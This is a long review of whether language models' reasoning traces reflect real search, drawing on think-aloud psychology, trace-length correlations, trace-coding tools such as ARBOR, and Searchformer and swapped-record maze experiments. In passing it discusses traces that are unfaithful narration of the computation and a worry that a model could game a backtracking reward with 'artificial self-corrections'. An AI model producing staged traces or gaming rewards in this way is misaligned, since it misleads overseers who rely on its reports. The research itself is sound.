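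Even a perfectly accurate report would be incomplete, because skilled steps happen too fast to leave anything in attention. This is why most adults can't say how they know that 8 × 3 is 24. A transcript that meets the conditions is therefore stronger evidence that the thoughts it contains occurred than that no others did.

These conditions are hard to apply to language models. A trace is concurrent in that it comes before the final answer, but the network's internal state may already determine that answer. Nobody has established what in a network would correspond to the contents of a person's attention. (The Transformer component called "attention" is different; it moves information between tokens.) Users also often tell a model to explain or justify its steps, which Ericsson and Simon warned against.

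### People who gave the wrong reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the best-known evidence against self-reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, nobody mentioned position. Most credited the knit, weave or sheerness, according to a later account by Wilson and Nisbett. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

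Another of their examples comes from the psychologist Norman Maier's 1931 experiments on problem solving. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Yet most said that the idea had just come to them, and fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord even under persistent questioning. Maier first gave some of them a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord, and all of these people said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

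Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices, so they offer a plausible theory instead. In support, they noted that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to guess the same causes that the participants reported. Giving such a reason therefore doesn't require introspection. A language model can draw on the enormous number of plausible reasons in the human text it was trained on.

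Ericsson and Simon could accept all of this, because the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made, and its cause had probably never entered their attention. Had they thought aloud while comparing the stockings, they might have said "this one feels softer", which could have been an accurate report of a passing thought without being the reason for the choice. So the two positions conflict less than they seem to, since people can accurately report what they are thinking without being able to report what made them choose. To say that someone genuinely searched is to make a claim about what made them choose.

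### Search requires uncertainty

In *Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search* (Hutchinson, Stephens and colleagues, 2012), a group of mostly behavioural biologists took a more biological approach to defining search. They wanted a definition that covered both a foraging animal and a person solving an anagram in their head. They couldn't agree on a single sentence, so they listed components: a goal, uncertainty about where it lies, changes of position adapted to finding it, and often a rule for when to stop. A position could be something other than a place, such as the collection of numbers still available in the 24 puzzle.

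The important addition is uncertainty. Walking straight towards a visible target isn't a search, and neither is looking up a passage in a book's index. Leafing through the book for the passage is a search, even though it may end on the same page. Similarly, a solver who already knows that the answer is 8 / (3 − 8/3) isn't searching for it, however many failed attempts they write first. Requiring uncertainty excludes this kind of recited solution, which Lu and colleagues' definition counts as search. It also excludes the binary algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which involves no uncertainty about which step leads to the answer.

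Hutchinson and colleagues add that search normally takes several steps, with information from earlier steps guiding later choices. They write that "a single-step process of selection between options is not search". The working definition of genuine search also requires later choices to depend on earlier steps.

The condition that search involves uncertainty excludes too much if taken literally. Hutchinson and colleagues say that a blind organism following a fixed rule that never fails to reach its target is like someone walking towards a target they can see. But depth-first search through a finite set of states also follows a fixed rule and always finds a solution if there is one, and computer scientists call it search. A better test is whether the searcher knows, when choosing, which option leads to the goal. This knowledge can be partial. A model might half remember a formula, try it first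 and keep other candidates in reserve, which would be a short search with a very good first guess.

Uncertainty is also hard to observe. Some ants return straight to their nests after a winding trip by keeping track of their own movements. This method is approximate, so they routinely have to search, even though an onlooker would think they know the way. Hutchinson and colleagues conclude that recognizing a search may require knowing the underlying mechanism and how well it performs. For a reasoning model, one would want to know how likely it was, before writing the trace, to give the answer it eventually gave. Phrases like "maybe" and "let me try" can't settle that, because a model can write them whether or not it is uncertain.

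### A think-aloud study of the 24 puzzle

The think-aloud method fell out of favour in cognitive science largely because transcripts take a long time to code. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding with language models and tested this approach on the Game of 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud while solving ten puzzles each, with up to three minutes per puzzle. Software prompted people to speak more when they fell quiet. A control group of 60 solved puzzles without being asked to talk.

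A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a search graph much like those of Newell and Simon, with collections of numbers as nodes and arithmetic operations as links. Another program checked the graph for errors, such as the use of a number that was no longer available, and returned it for correction up to five times. After discarding silent, irrelevant and faulty recordings, Wurgaft and colleagues were left with 4,947 attempts by 541 people.

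To test the coding, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand and measured how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best models came fairly close. The hand coders averaged over eight hours for the 50 attempts. At that rate, the full set would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded it in under two hours for $74.

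The graphs show that people returned to the same short sequences of operations far more often than a program making random legal moves. Failed attempts contained more operations than successful ones. People did worst on puzzles that can't be solved without division, succeeding 20% of the time compared with 59% on the rest, and 47% of those who failed one of these puzzles never tried division at all. The puzzle with 3, 3, 8 and 8 also requires division, so "Try a fraction" is a step that many people would miss. People worked backwards from the goal in only 9% of attempts, but those who set one such subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none (65% against 53%).

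None of this establishes that people were searching, because the coding scheme assumes that they were. It turns every usable transcript into a search graph, whatever process produced the transcript, and the graph cannot represent a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here." Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge both points. Anyone who asks a language model to mark the candidates and backtracking in another model's trace will face the same problem.

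People in the control group, who weren't asked to talk, solved 53% of their puzzles, compared with 49% for people who thought aloud on the same ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The control group was also about seven seconds faster on average. The same puzzles were hard for both groups. So people didn't need to think aloud to solve the puzzles. Psychologists can also study planning without speech, for instance by inferring from people's moves how far ahead they look in a four-in-a-row game.

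### Human thinking time and trace length

Response time is another measure that doesn't rely on what people say. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) gave people and DeepSeek-R1 the same problems from seven tasks, and compared how many seconds people took with how many tokens the model wrote. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, simple arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about transforming coloured grids took the most of both.

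In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report an average correlation of 0.57 between human time and trace length within a task, and a correlation of 0.97 between the averages of the seven tasks. A correlation of 0.57 means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The 0.97 correlation is based on only seven data points, one per task.

A natural reading of the correlations is that harder problems need more search and that both people and models do more of it. Three published letters disputed how much the correlations can support. Hu (2026) argued in one of them that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without faithfully representing its computation. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace needn't be faithful for its length to track how much thinking a problem takes. That is a fair defence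 of their finding, but it also means that the finding is little evidence of whether the written search is real. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the actual computation probably isn't linguistic.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct challenge in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. They varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer to add the two-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learn from examples in which harder problems have longer solutions, and simply reproduce that pattern.

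Hu and Wang's own experiment complicates this. They ran two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that on arithmetic the setting hardly altered the length of the traces. Comparing effort levels therefore can't show much about the effect of a longer trace, though the condition with no trace doesn't have this weakness. They also compared easier sums with harder ones, such as those that require carrying. The harder sums produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, but these were 16 comparisons repeated at three settings that barely differed. The result is still evidence against the idea that models write the same amount regardless of the problem.

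But Hu and Wang think that training gives the model a "compiled" sense of difficulty, like the habits of a practised expert, rather than that the model works out how much effort each problem needs as it goes along. A model with that sense could write long traces for hard problems without searching. Hu and Wang also cite earlier work on models trained to imitate the traces of reasoning models. Those models kept the form of long reasoning, but the average correlation with human effort fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

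Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule out learned cues to difficulty. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a very short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. Arthur argues that such problems, unlike logic puzzles, have no formal structure from which a model could tell that they are hard. He divided 160 problems among 120 people. After controlling for problem length, trace length correlated with the time people took for all seven reasoning models, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, and its correlation was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's.

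These results support the general correlation but are weak evidence of search. A model could write more whenever two explanations seem about equally good, which requires only a sense of how close the choice is. Hutchinson and colleagues don't count picking one of two given options as search unless the solver goes through further steps to decide.

The correlation also has exceptions. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 300 more tokens when asked to square a number than when asked to add and then square, although it was less accurate on the two-step task. Mazes offer a stricter test, because a program can calculate exactly how much search each one takes. Length is generally a poor guide to whether a search was genuine, because a model that has learned which puzzles people find hard would write longer narration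 for those puzzles even without searching.

### Words that the model reads back

All these comparisons treat a trace as the counterpart of human speech, but the two differ importantly because a trace can serve as the working memory of a search, which spoken words seldom do for an adult. A trace can do this because every token the model writes becomes part of its input. People who think aloud can stop talking and carry on thinking, as Wurgaft and colleagues' control group effectively did. The speech of those who did think aloud was mostly a by-product of their thinking.

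Scratch paper is a closer human analogy. Someone doing long multiplication by hand writes down rows of digits and later adds them up, so if another person secretly changed a digit, the answer would usually change. When a historian described Richard Feynman's notes as a record of his work, Feynman objected that he had done the work on the paper. Children's habit of talking themselves through a task may be another parallel. *Private speech* compares this habit with reasoning traces, though it describes the traces' likeness to human inner speech as at least superficial.

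This difference weakens the objection from Nisbett and Wilson. Their shoppers were wrong because they were describing a process they couldn't observe. A model can search in its trace without observing its own processing. If it writes "8 × 3 leaves two numbers over", reads that back and tries something else as a result, the sentence is part of the search, even if the model has no insight into itself. But if a user asks afterwards how the model found the answer, its reply is a retrospective explanation, like the shopper's remark about the weave.

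But a model that can use its text as working memory may not do so, or may not use the text as a human reader would. Researchers quoted in TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM ‘reasoning’* (2025) argue that a trace's resemblance to tidy human scratch work is little evidence that it serves the same purpose. On the five tasks where Vankov and colleagues' model did about as well without a trace, it evidently didn't need one. Korbak and colleagues' argument about working memory implies that a model should need one on hard enough problems.

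Nisbett and Wilson's problem also applies to individual steps in a trace. "That leaves an 8 and a 3 over, so it doesn't count" contains a verdict and a reason for it. The model may be searching, in that it acts on the verdict, even if the reason is a plausible invention and something else in its activations led it to reject the candidate. An experimenter could change the reason to "that comes to 25" and leave the verdict alone. If the model continues as before, the stated reason probably wasn't guiding it.

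Changing the trace's evaluation of a candidate solution is a better test of search, but the result can be ambiguous. Suppose an experimenter edits the trace to include the false statement that 8 × 3 uses all four numbers and is a solution. A model that was only narrating might ignore the statement and give the formula it remembered. A model that was searching carefully might also ignore it, after rechecking the numbers and noticing the mistake. The test is most informative when the model can't easily recheck the false evaluation.

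## Observational studies: coding traces for candidates, evaluation and backtracking

The easiest way to look for search is to mark the candidates, evaluations and returns to earlier points in the traces that models write. This doesn't require editing the traces or examining the network's internals, so researchers can do it for tens of thousands of traces. The results depend heavily on the coding method. A program that counts the word "wait" and one that works out the state of a puzzle after every step can disagree about whether a passage contains any search.

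### Early readings of o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (January 2025), Xiang, Snell and colleagues asked whether the first reasoning models carried out "in-context search", meaning search written out within a single text. They read successful traces by several models for the same maths problem. In the trace from OpenAI's o1, consecutive steps often didn't follow from each other, and the model kept returning to the same points and repeating itself. DeepSeek-R1's trace ran more smoothly and contained more self-evaluation. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to attempt a whole solution and then start again from the beginning, even after it had solved the problem.

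For comparison, Xiang and colleagues ran search programs on the problem, with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposing the steps. On its own, Gemini solved the problem in 8 of 128 attempts. The programs scored each partial solution by having Gemini complete it 128 times and taking the share of correct answers. One program used a variant of A\*, which always extended the partial solution with the highest score. Another used Monte Carlo tree search, which also gives some priority to steps it has rarely tried. A single Monte Carlo tree took up to 20 million tokens and cost about $100. The Monte Carlo search, written out as text, jumps between branches and repeats itself, much as o1's trace does.

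Xiang and colleagues' evidence is that o1's output resembles a search on one problem. They say they aren't claiming that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. They suggest that OpenAI trained it on written-out searches, which would explain the style. Reward-based training could also explain it, since the outputs of DeepSeek's R1-Zero came to look like search when the model was rewarded only for correct answers and formatting. Kanishk Gandhi, one of Xiang's co-authors, led another study in 2025 that listed four "cognitive behaviors" to look for in traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the goal). Nearly every later coding scheme includes backtracking, though researchers don't agree on how to define it.

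### Counting marker words

The crudest automatic method is to search for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace on which this fails badly. The model got stuck and repeated "Alternatively, perhaps the code is correct and the error is not there" until the trace ended, and a word count would record a new alternative each time.

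Marker words also don't show whether a change of course was sensible or premature. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, compared the words with a program that calculates whether a line of work can still succeed. Half of the steps that the words flagged as premature switches had left a dead end. A developer who penalized "alternatively" would therefore suppress good backtracking about as often as bad. A search for marker words can also miss an idea that the model drops without using one, or an old result that it derives again in different wording.

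### Judges with written definitions

A more flexible method is to give a language model the trace and a definition of what to mark. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to count backtracking in 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to study a small model that the researchers had trained to find explanations for observations. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws a trace as a graph. The three papers differ on what has to go wrong before a passage counts as backtracking.

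| Study | Definition of backtracking | Does moving between two workable options count? |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | The model "revises or abandons a previous step, approach, or calculation" | Probably, if it switches method |
| Salimi and colleagues | The model explicitly identifies "an error or flaw" and changes direction | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The model goes back because its strategy "cannot produce a feasible solution" | No |

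Suppose a model starts to multiply, writes "alternatively, I could divide first", and divides. Roytburg and colleagues' prompt doesn't address this case directly, but it lists "alternatively" as a sign of backtracking and mentions exploring another path, so their judge would probably count the switch as backtracking. Salimi and colleagues' prompt excludes "comparing two valid paths" from backtracking, and they count it separately as branching. So one paper may report more backtracking than another only because it used a looser definition.

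Zhang and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply because whether a strategy can succeed depends on the problem and may not be evident from the text. Suppose a model working on 3, 3, 8 and 8 computes 8/3, writes "fractions won't work here", and starts again. The strategy had not failed, since 3, 8 and 8/3 are two moves from the solution, but the passage reads as if it had, and a judge would have to solve the puzzle to know otherwise.

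Roytburg and colleagues checked their judge against two people on 60 traces. On the 20 traces that both people coded, their rankings by amount of backtracking correlated at 0.91, and the judge's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.72. Agreement on exact counts was much worse. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.71 for whether a trace contained any backtracking but only 0.23 for how much. As an example of why, the researchers note that four suggested approaches in a row could be "four backtracks, one backtrack into uncertainty, or none". Their counts can therefore be used to rank models, but the exact values mean little.

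The rankings don't closely match accuracy either. Of the 12 models, QwQ-32B backtracked the most and Gemma-3-12B the least, yet their average accuracy was 51% and 49% respectively.

Salimi and colleagues measured backtracking and branching before and after training that rewarded only correct answers. Backtracking rose from 0.69 to 0.93 instances per trace, while branching fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.16. They decided against rewarding backtracking directly because a model could earn the reward by writing "artificial self-corrections".

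### Turning a trace into a tree

Counting instances of backtracking leaves out what the model went back to. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, tried to recover this with LCoT2Tree, a tool that uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to convert a trace into a tree. It works in five stages:

1. The language model summarizes the trace as a sketch with numbered steps.
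2. A program splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. It compares each thought with the previous one and labels it a continuation, an exploration, a backtrack or a verification.
5. A program builds the tree. A thought that belongs to a later step than the latest node becomes that node's child. Otherwise the program goes back to the most recent node at the step before the thought's own, and starts a new branch there.

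For the invented trace that rejects 8 × 3 and then finds the fraction, the sketch might have two steps, combining numbers and checking the result. "8 × 3 = 24" belongs to step 1 and the remark about the leftover 8 and 3 belongs to step 2, so the program makes the remark a child of the multiplication. "Try a fraction" belongs to step 1 again, so the program returns to the root and starts a second branch.

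The tree represents the trace reasonably well, but the last rule fails when a model returns to an older idea. Suppose the model computes 8/3, can't see how to use it, tries 8 + 3, and then goes back to 8/3 and subtracts it from 3. If the subtraction belongs to step 2, the program attaches it to the latest node, which is 8 + 3. Stage 4 may still label the move "backtrack", but the tree doesn't show the return to an earlier state. The method also depends on marker words, so a change of idea without one of the listed phrases may not start a new thought.

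Fang and colleagues' method for coding problems is more flexible here. A language model goes through the segments in order and can attach each one to any existing node, as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing. The rephrasing relation lets the tree record that a passage repeats an earlier one.

Zhang and colleagues tested how accurately five language models build such trees, using 130 traces with reference graphs. GPT-5.4 drew the reference graphs, and people then reviewed them and threw out unreliable cases. The models gave 71% to 80% of the nodes the right type, and their graphs scored 68 to 72 out of 100 for similarity to the reference.

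### Predicting correct answers from trees

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the shape of a tree predicts whether the answer is right. For each of five reasoning models, they collected 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses on each of four benchmarks, so guessing would score 50%. They trained a graph neural network to classify the trees and compared it with a simple statistical model that used only the length of the trace. The table gives average accuracy on held-out traces.

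| Reasoning model | From length | From the tree |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.8% | 75.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4% | 77.1% |
| Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Grok-3-mini-beta | 67.4% | 75.7% |

The tree helped most on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, where length is a poor guide. It barely helped on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, where the gain for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.05 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because a neural network that takes a whole graph as input can fit more complicated patterns than a formula with one input.

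"Over-branching" was among the patterns associated with wrong answers, but it may not cause errors, since a hard problem may make a model both try more things and fail more often. One result from Jiang and colleagues partly avoids this objection. Using the tree classifier to help choose among a model's responses to the same question improved accuracy, and the question's difficulty is the same for every response. This is still a correlation, though, and it could hold even if none of the answers depended on what the model had written.

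In an April 2026 study, Fang and colleagues used three programming benchmarks. They made harder problems by feeding one program's output into another, so a model had to compute *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*)). DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at filling in missing code, for example, fell from 69% on single programs to 17% on pairs. The researchers trained classifiers on traces from single programs and tested them on traces from all levels of difficulty, including chains of three. They report that the classifiers correctly predicted up to 89% of outcomes.

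The 89% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models succeeded. On single problems from one of the benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 was right 94% of the time. If a test set kept that proportion, always predicting success would be 94% accurate. The classifiers also used the length of the trace, its vocabulary and counts of explicit backtracking, so their accuracy doesn't measure the value of the tree alone. Having the model retry suspicious traces did improve results on the simpler problems, but this only requires the warning signs to correlate with failure.

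### Tracking the state of the problem

ARBOR, released in October 2026, is stricter because it tracks what the model has established as well as how the text is organized. A language model labels each step of the trace with one of seven operations. The examples here are invented.

| Operation | Effect on the tree | Example from a 24 puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Derive | Adds a result below the one it depends on | "8 − 3 = 5, leaving 3 and 8" |
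| Assume | Opens a branch for a hypothesis | "Suppose the last step is a division" |
| Verify | Records a verdict on a result | "Yes, 8 − 3 is 5" |
| Prune | Closes a result and everything below it | "5, 3 and 8 can't make 24, so drop that" |
| Confirm | Commits to an answer | "The answer is 8 / (3 − 8/3)" |
| Restate | Notes that the model has repeated a result | "So we have 5, 3 and 8" |
| Meta | None | "Hmm, let me think" |

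The language model also translates the content into a fixed format, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same fact. An ordinary program then builds the tree and checks whether a derived result follows from the current state, whether a correct solution is still reachable, and whether a final answer is correct. The language model's labels were at least 89% accurate on each task when compared with Li and colleagues' reference labels, but one wrong label can distort the tree for later steps.

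With this record, ARBOR tests for 11 kinds of failure. *Re-derivation* means the model derives a result it already has, after deriving or verifying others in between. *Derive-after-prune* means the model derives something from a hypothesis it has already rejected. Neither test depends on how the model words the step.

#### "Wait", followed by the same calculation

Consider this invented passage about 3, 3, 8 and 8:

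> 8 − 3 = 5, which leaves 3 and 8. Or 8 + 3 = 11, which also leaves 3 and 8. Wait. 8 − 3 = 5, so that gives 5, 3 and 8.

A marker-word count includes "Wait" as a change of course. LCoT2Tree would split the text there and draw the second subtraction as a new branch if it matched both subtractions to the same step. Salimi and colleagues' definition excludes the passage because the model hasn't identified an error. In ARBOR, "Wait" is a meta step with no effect. The second subtraction produces a result already in the tree, so it is a re-derivation. The passage contains two candidates, with no evaluation of either.

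Suppose that after the first subtraction the model had written "5, 3 and 8 can't make 24, so drop that", and had later continued with "5 × 3 = 15". The rejection was correct, and the model ignored it. ARBOR would flag the multiplication as derive-after-prune. This failure is more telling about whether the search is genuine, because a written evaluation didn't control what the model did next. Li and colleagues found many such steps in traces for the 24 game. In these steps, both in that game and in a set of logic puzzles, the model usually went back into a branch that really was dead, without first withdrawing its rejection. Traces with this failure were more likely to run out of tokens.

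Repetition is harder to judge. When the model verified a result again, it changed its verdict in fewer than 5% of cases, and when it derived a result again, later steps rarely built on the new copy. Li and colleagues conclude that the repetition did not help the model. But confirming a correct result still counts as checking, and if a trace contains the same result twice, the text can't show which copy the network used.

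#### How reliable the labels are

Four experts reviewed steps that ARBOR and simpler methods had flagged. They confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported deductions, compared with 9% for a process reward model, a neural network trained to score individual steps. For repetition, they confirmed 64% of ARBOR's flags and 62% of those from a measure of how similar nearby sentences are. They confirmed only 32% of the cases where ARBOR flagged the model as abandoning a promising line too early, little better than the 27% for marker words. The experts had also seen ARBOR's record of the abandoned branch, because it is rarely clear from the text whether that branch could still have succeeded.

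ARBOR's advantage is clearest where a program can check a step against the rules. Its main results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and the method needs problems with checkable answers and a finite number of states. Within those limits, it can show which states a trace visited, which it missed, and how much it repeated. Earlier studies of reasoning models had used similar methods to find skipped states and loops.

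### Dependence in the text and in the network

ARBOR also traces a *dependency path* for each answer, the chain of written results that leads to it. On every task, most wrong answers had a step on this path that didn't follow from what came before, and few correct answers did. The bad step probably produced the wrong answer in some cases, but the path doesn't prove this, because the program links steps by their content. It will draw a valid path through 8/3 and 1/3 to 24 even for a solution that the model remembered. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are "not ground truth about why a model reasons as it does".

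One of their results bears more directly on whether the model's choices depend on its evaluations. They trained a classifier to predict when the model would abandon a branch that could still succeed. On the 24 game, the most useful information was whether the model had verified its current result. The classifier scored 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for one given only the sequence of operations and the position in the trace. The separation was weaker on the other two tasks. Written checks and choices therefore go together, at least in this puzzle. This could be because the model acts on its checks, or because some process in the network's activations produces both.

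Between a sixth and a third of the failing traces contained a complete correct solution. The model continued past it and, in most of these cases, gave a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. This counts somewhat against the idea that the correct answer was fixed at the start and the trace was only filler, though a wrong answer may have been fixed instead. When a model proposes the same answer repeatedly, it is similarly unclear when that answer was fixed.

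Roytburg and colleagues tested whether traces help other models by giving the opening parts to two weaker models, which had to finish the problems. Of the 12 reasoning models compared, Kimi-K2-Thinking produced the traces that helped most. The traces of gpt-oss-120b, the most accurate of the 12, helped second least. A trace that helps a weaker model must contain something useful, but the model that wrote it may not have needed it to answer.

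## Training experiments: models taught on correct and on irrelevant search records

A finished trace is hard to interpret partly because outsiders seldom know what training text led the model to write that way. Some researchers avoid this by training a small network from scratch on *search records*, the step-by-step logs of an ordinary search program. They know what each line of a record means, and another program can check every line the network writes. They can also train a second network on records unrelated to the problem being solved and see whether it does any worse.

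### Searchformer and Stream of Search

In *Beyond A\** (2024), Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues taught Transformers to write out A\* searches for mazes and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. An A\* program logged its operations. In one small maze, the line "create 0 1 c1 c2" means that the program put the cell at (0, 1) on its open list, one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A "close" line means that it moved a cell to the closed list. Some networks learned from each problem followed by its log and then its shortest path, while others learned only from the problems and paths.

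The networks trained on logs found the shortest path more often than a larger network trained only on paths, even with a tenth as many training examples. In one experiment the A\* program broke ties in a fixed way, so each maze had exactly one correct log. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the networks generated thousands of tokens of log and path without an error. They probably could not have done this without following the algorithm, at least on mazes like those they trained on.

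Lehnert and colleagues then tried to shorten the searches. They trained a network on logs from a version of A\* that broke ties at random, and had it write several logs for each training problem. Whenever one of these ended in the shortest path and was shorter than the original log, they replaced the original with it in the training data. They then trained the network further. The resulting network, Searchformer, solved 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles with the fewest possible moves, and its searches took up to 26.8% fewer steps than A\*'s. Lehnert and colleagues claim that it no longer imitates A\* and has "discovered a new way of solving a planning problem".

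Kambhampati and colleagues call the claim questionable if it means that the network improves on A\*, which is already provably optimal for searching graphs. A shorter log can also mean two different things, which counting steps can't distinguish. The network may have learned which of several equally promising states to explore first, which would make it a better searcher. Or it may have worked out the path in its activations and left out states that a search would have to try and reject, in which case the log is less of a search.

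In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a network to solve Countdown, a version of the 24 puzzle in which the target varies. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the training data was 500,000 records from solver programs, only 57% of which reached a correct solution. The network did 25% better than one trained only on ideal solutions. After further training, the networks solved 36% of the problems they had previously failed to solve, including some that none of the solver programs could solve. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that language models can learn to solve problems by search.

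A later method produces training records that are partly staged. In *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), a program takes one of the network's failed searches, finds where the search missed the next step of the known solution, inserts that step, and deletes everything after it. The network then continues from there. The finished record reads as if the network had found the crucial step itself. A network trained on such records might learn to search better, or it might learn to write some failures and then guess.

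Searchformer and Stream of Search both beat networks that wrote no search, but some or all of their advantage may come from writing thousands of extra tokens rather than from the search itself. A better comparison is with a network that writes just as much about something irrelevant.

### Records from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues made that comparison in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on mazes in a 30 × 30 grid, using the same log format as Searchformer. The training mazes came either from Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, or from Searchformer's method, which places walls at random and can leave loops. They trained each network on 500,000 mazes of one kind and tested it on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds: the two used in training, two more without loops (Kruskal and depth-first), and open,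 cave-like "Drunkard" mazes carved out by a random walk.

Their validator replays each record that a network writes while keeping its own open and closed lists. It reports an error if the record

- contains a garbled line,
- enters a wall,
- adds a cell that isn't next to the one just closed,
- closes a cell twice, or closes one that isn't on the open list,
- never closes the goal, or
- leads to a different path from the one the network then gives.

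The validator checks the path separately. A path is correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal, even if a shorter path exists.

To create irrelevant records, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the search records among the mazes. Each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the record of a search through another maze, with a different start and goal. Each column of the table shows the results for one network, labelled by the mazes and records it was trained on. The main figures are the percentage of test mazes for which the network found a correct path, and the figures in brackets are the percentage of those correct paths that came after a valid record.

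| Test mazes | Wilson, no records | Wilson, correct records | Wilson, swapped records | Searchformer-style, correct records | Searchformer-style, swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Drunkard | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
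| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

The swapped networks never wrote a valid record. They typically began by closing a cell that wasn't the start, as a search through a different maze would. Yet they found the path about as often as networks trained on correct records, and on Drunkard mazes one of them succeeded 95.4% of the time, compared with 62.1% for a network trained on correct records. When the researchers repeated the training from different random starting weights, the swapped networks trained on Searchformer-style mazes again led on all five kinds of maze.

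A swapped network's record is narration, since it contains no information about the route through the maze the network was given. The network must therefore work out the path in its activations, perhaps while writing the record or while writing the path one step at a time. The result also shows that mazes of this size aren't hard enough to require a written search.

Although a network can gain from training on irrelevant records, other networks may still use theirs. The swapped networks were trained on useless records, so training favored ignoring them. The other networks were trained on records that always contained the answer. If they had ignored their records too, the two groups would probably have done about equally well. The large gap on Drunkard mazes hints that at least some networks relied on their records and did worse when the records were wrong. Some of the gap may instead come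 from failures to finish properly. For the networks trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the validator found garbled text in 31% of the correct-record network's responses, compared with 4% of the swapped network's.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of correct and swapped records, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy first fell as the share of swapped records grew, to 65% of Wilson mazes solved with a quarter swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three quarters. It then rose with further swapping, until it matched or exceeded that of the network trained only on correct records. Meanwhile, the share of correct paths that followed a valid record fell from 85% to 81% to 30%, and finally to zero. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the training text matters more than correctness. An alternative explanation is that a network can learn to rely on records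 that are always right or to ignore records that are always wrong, but can't safely do either when the two are mixed.

### How closely validity and correctness go together

In Valmeekam and colleagues' results, the Wilson network wrote a valid record before 97.7% of its correct paths on mazes of the kind it trained on. These results don't support the "pronounced lack of correlation" that the researchers describe between valid records and correct paths.

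Their error counts support the same conclusion. If we pool the counts in their tables across all five kinds of maze, both networks trained on correct records produced a correct path at least 80% of the time after a legal record, but at most 27% of the time after a readable but illegal one. The association is strong, even though part of the contrast arises because the Wilson network failed completely on two unfamiliar kinds of maze.

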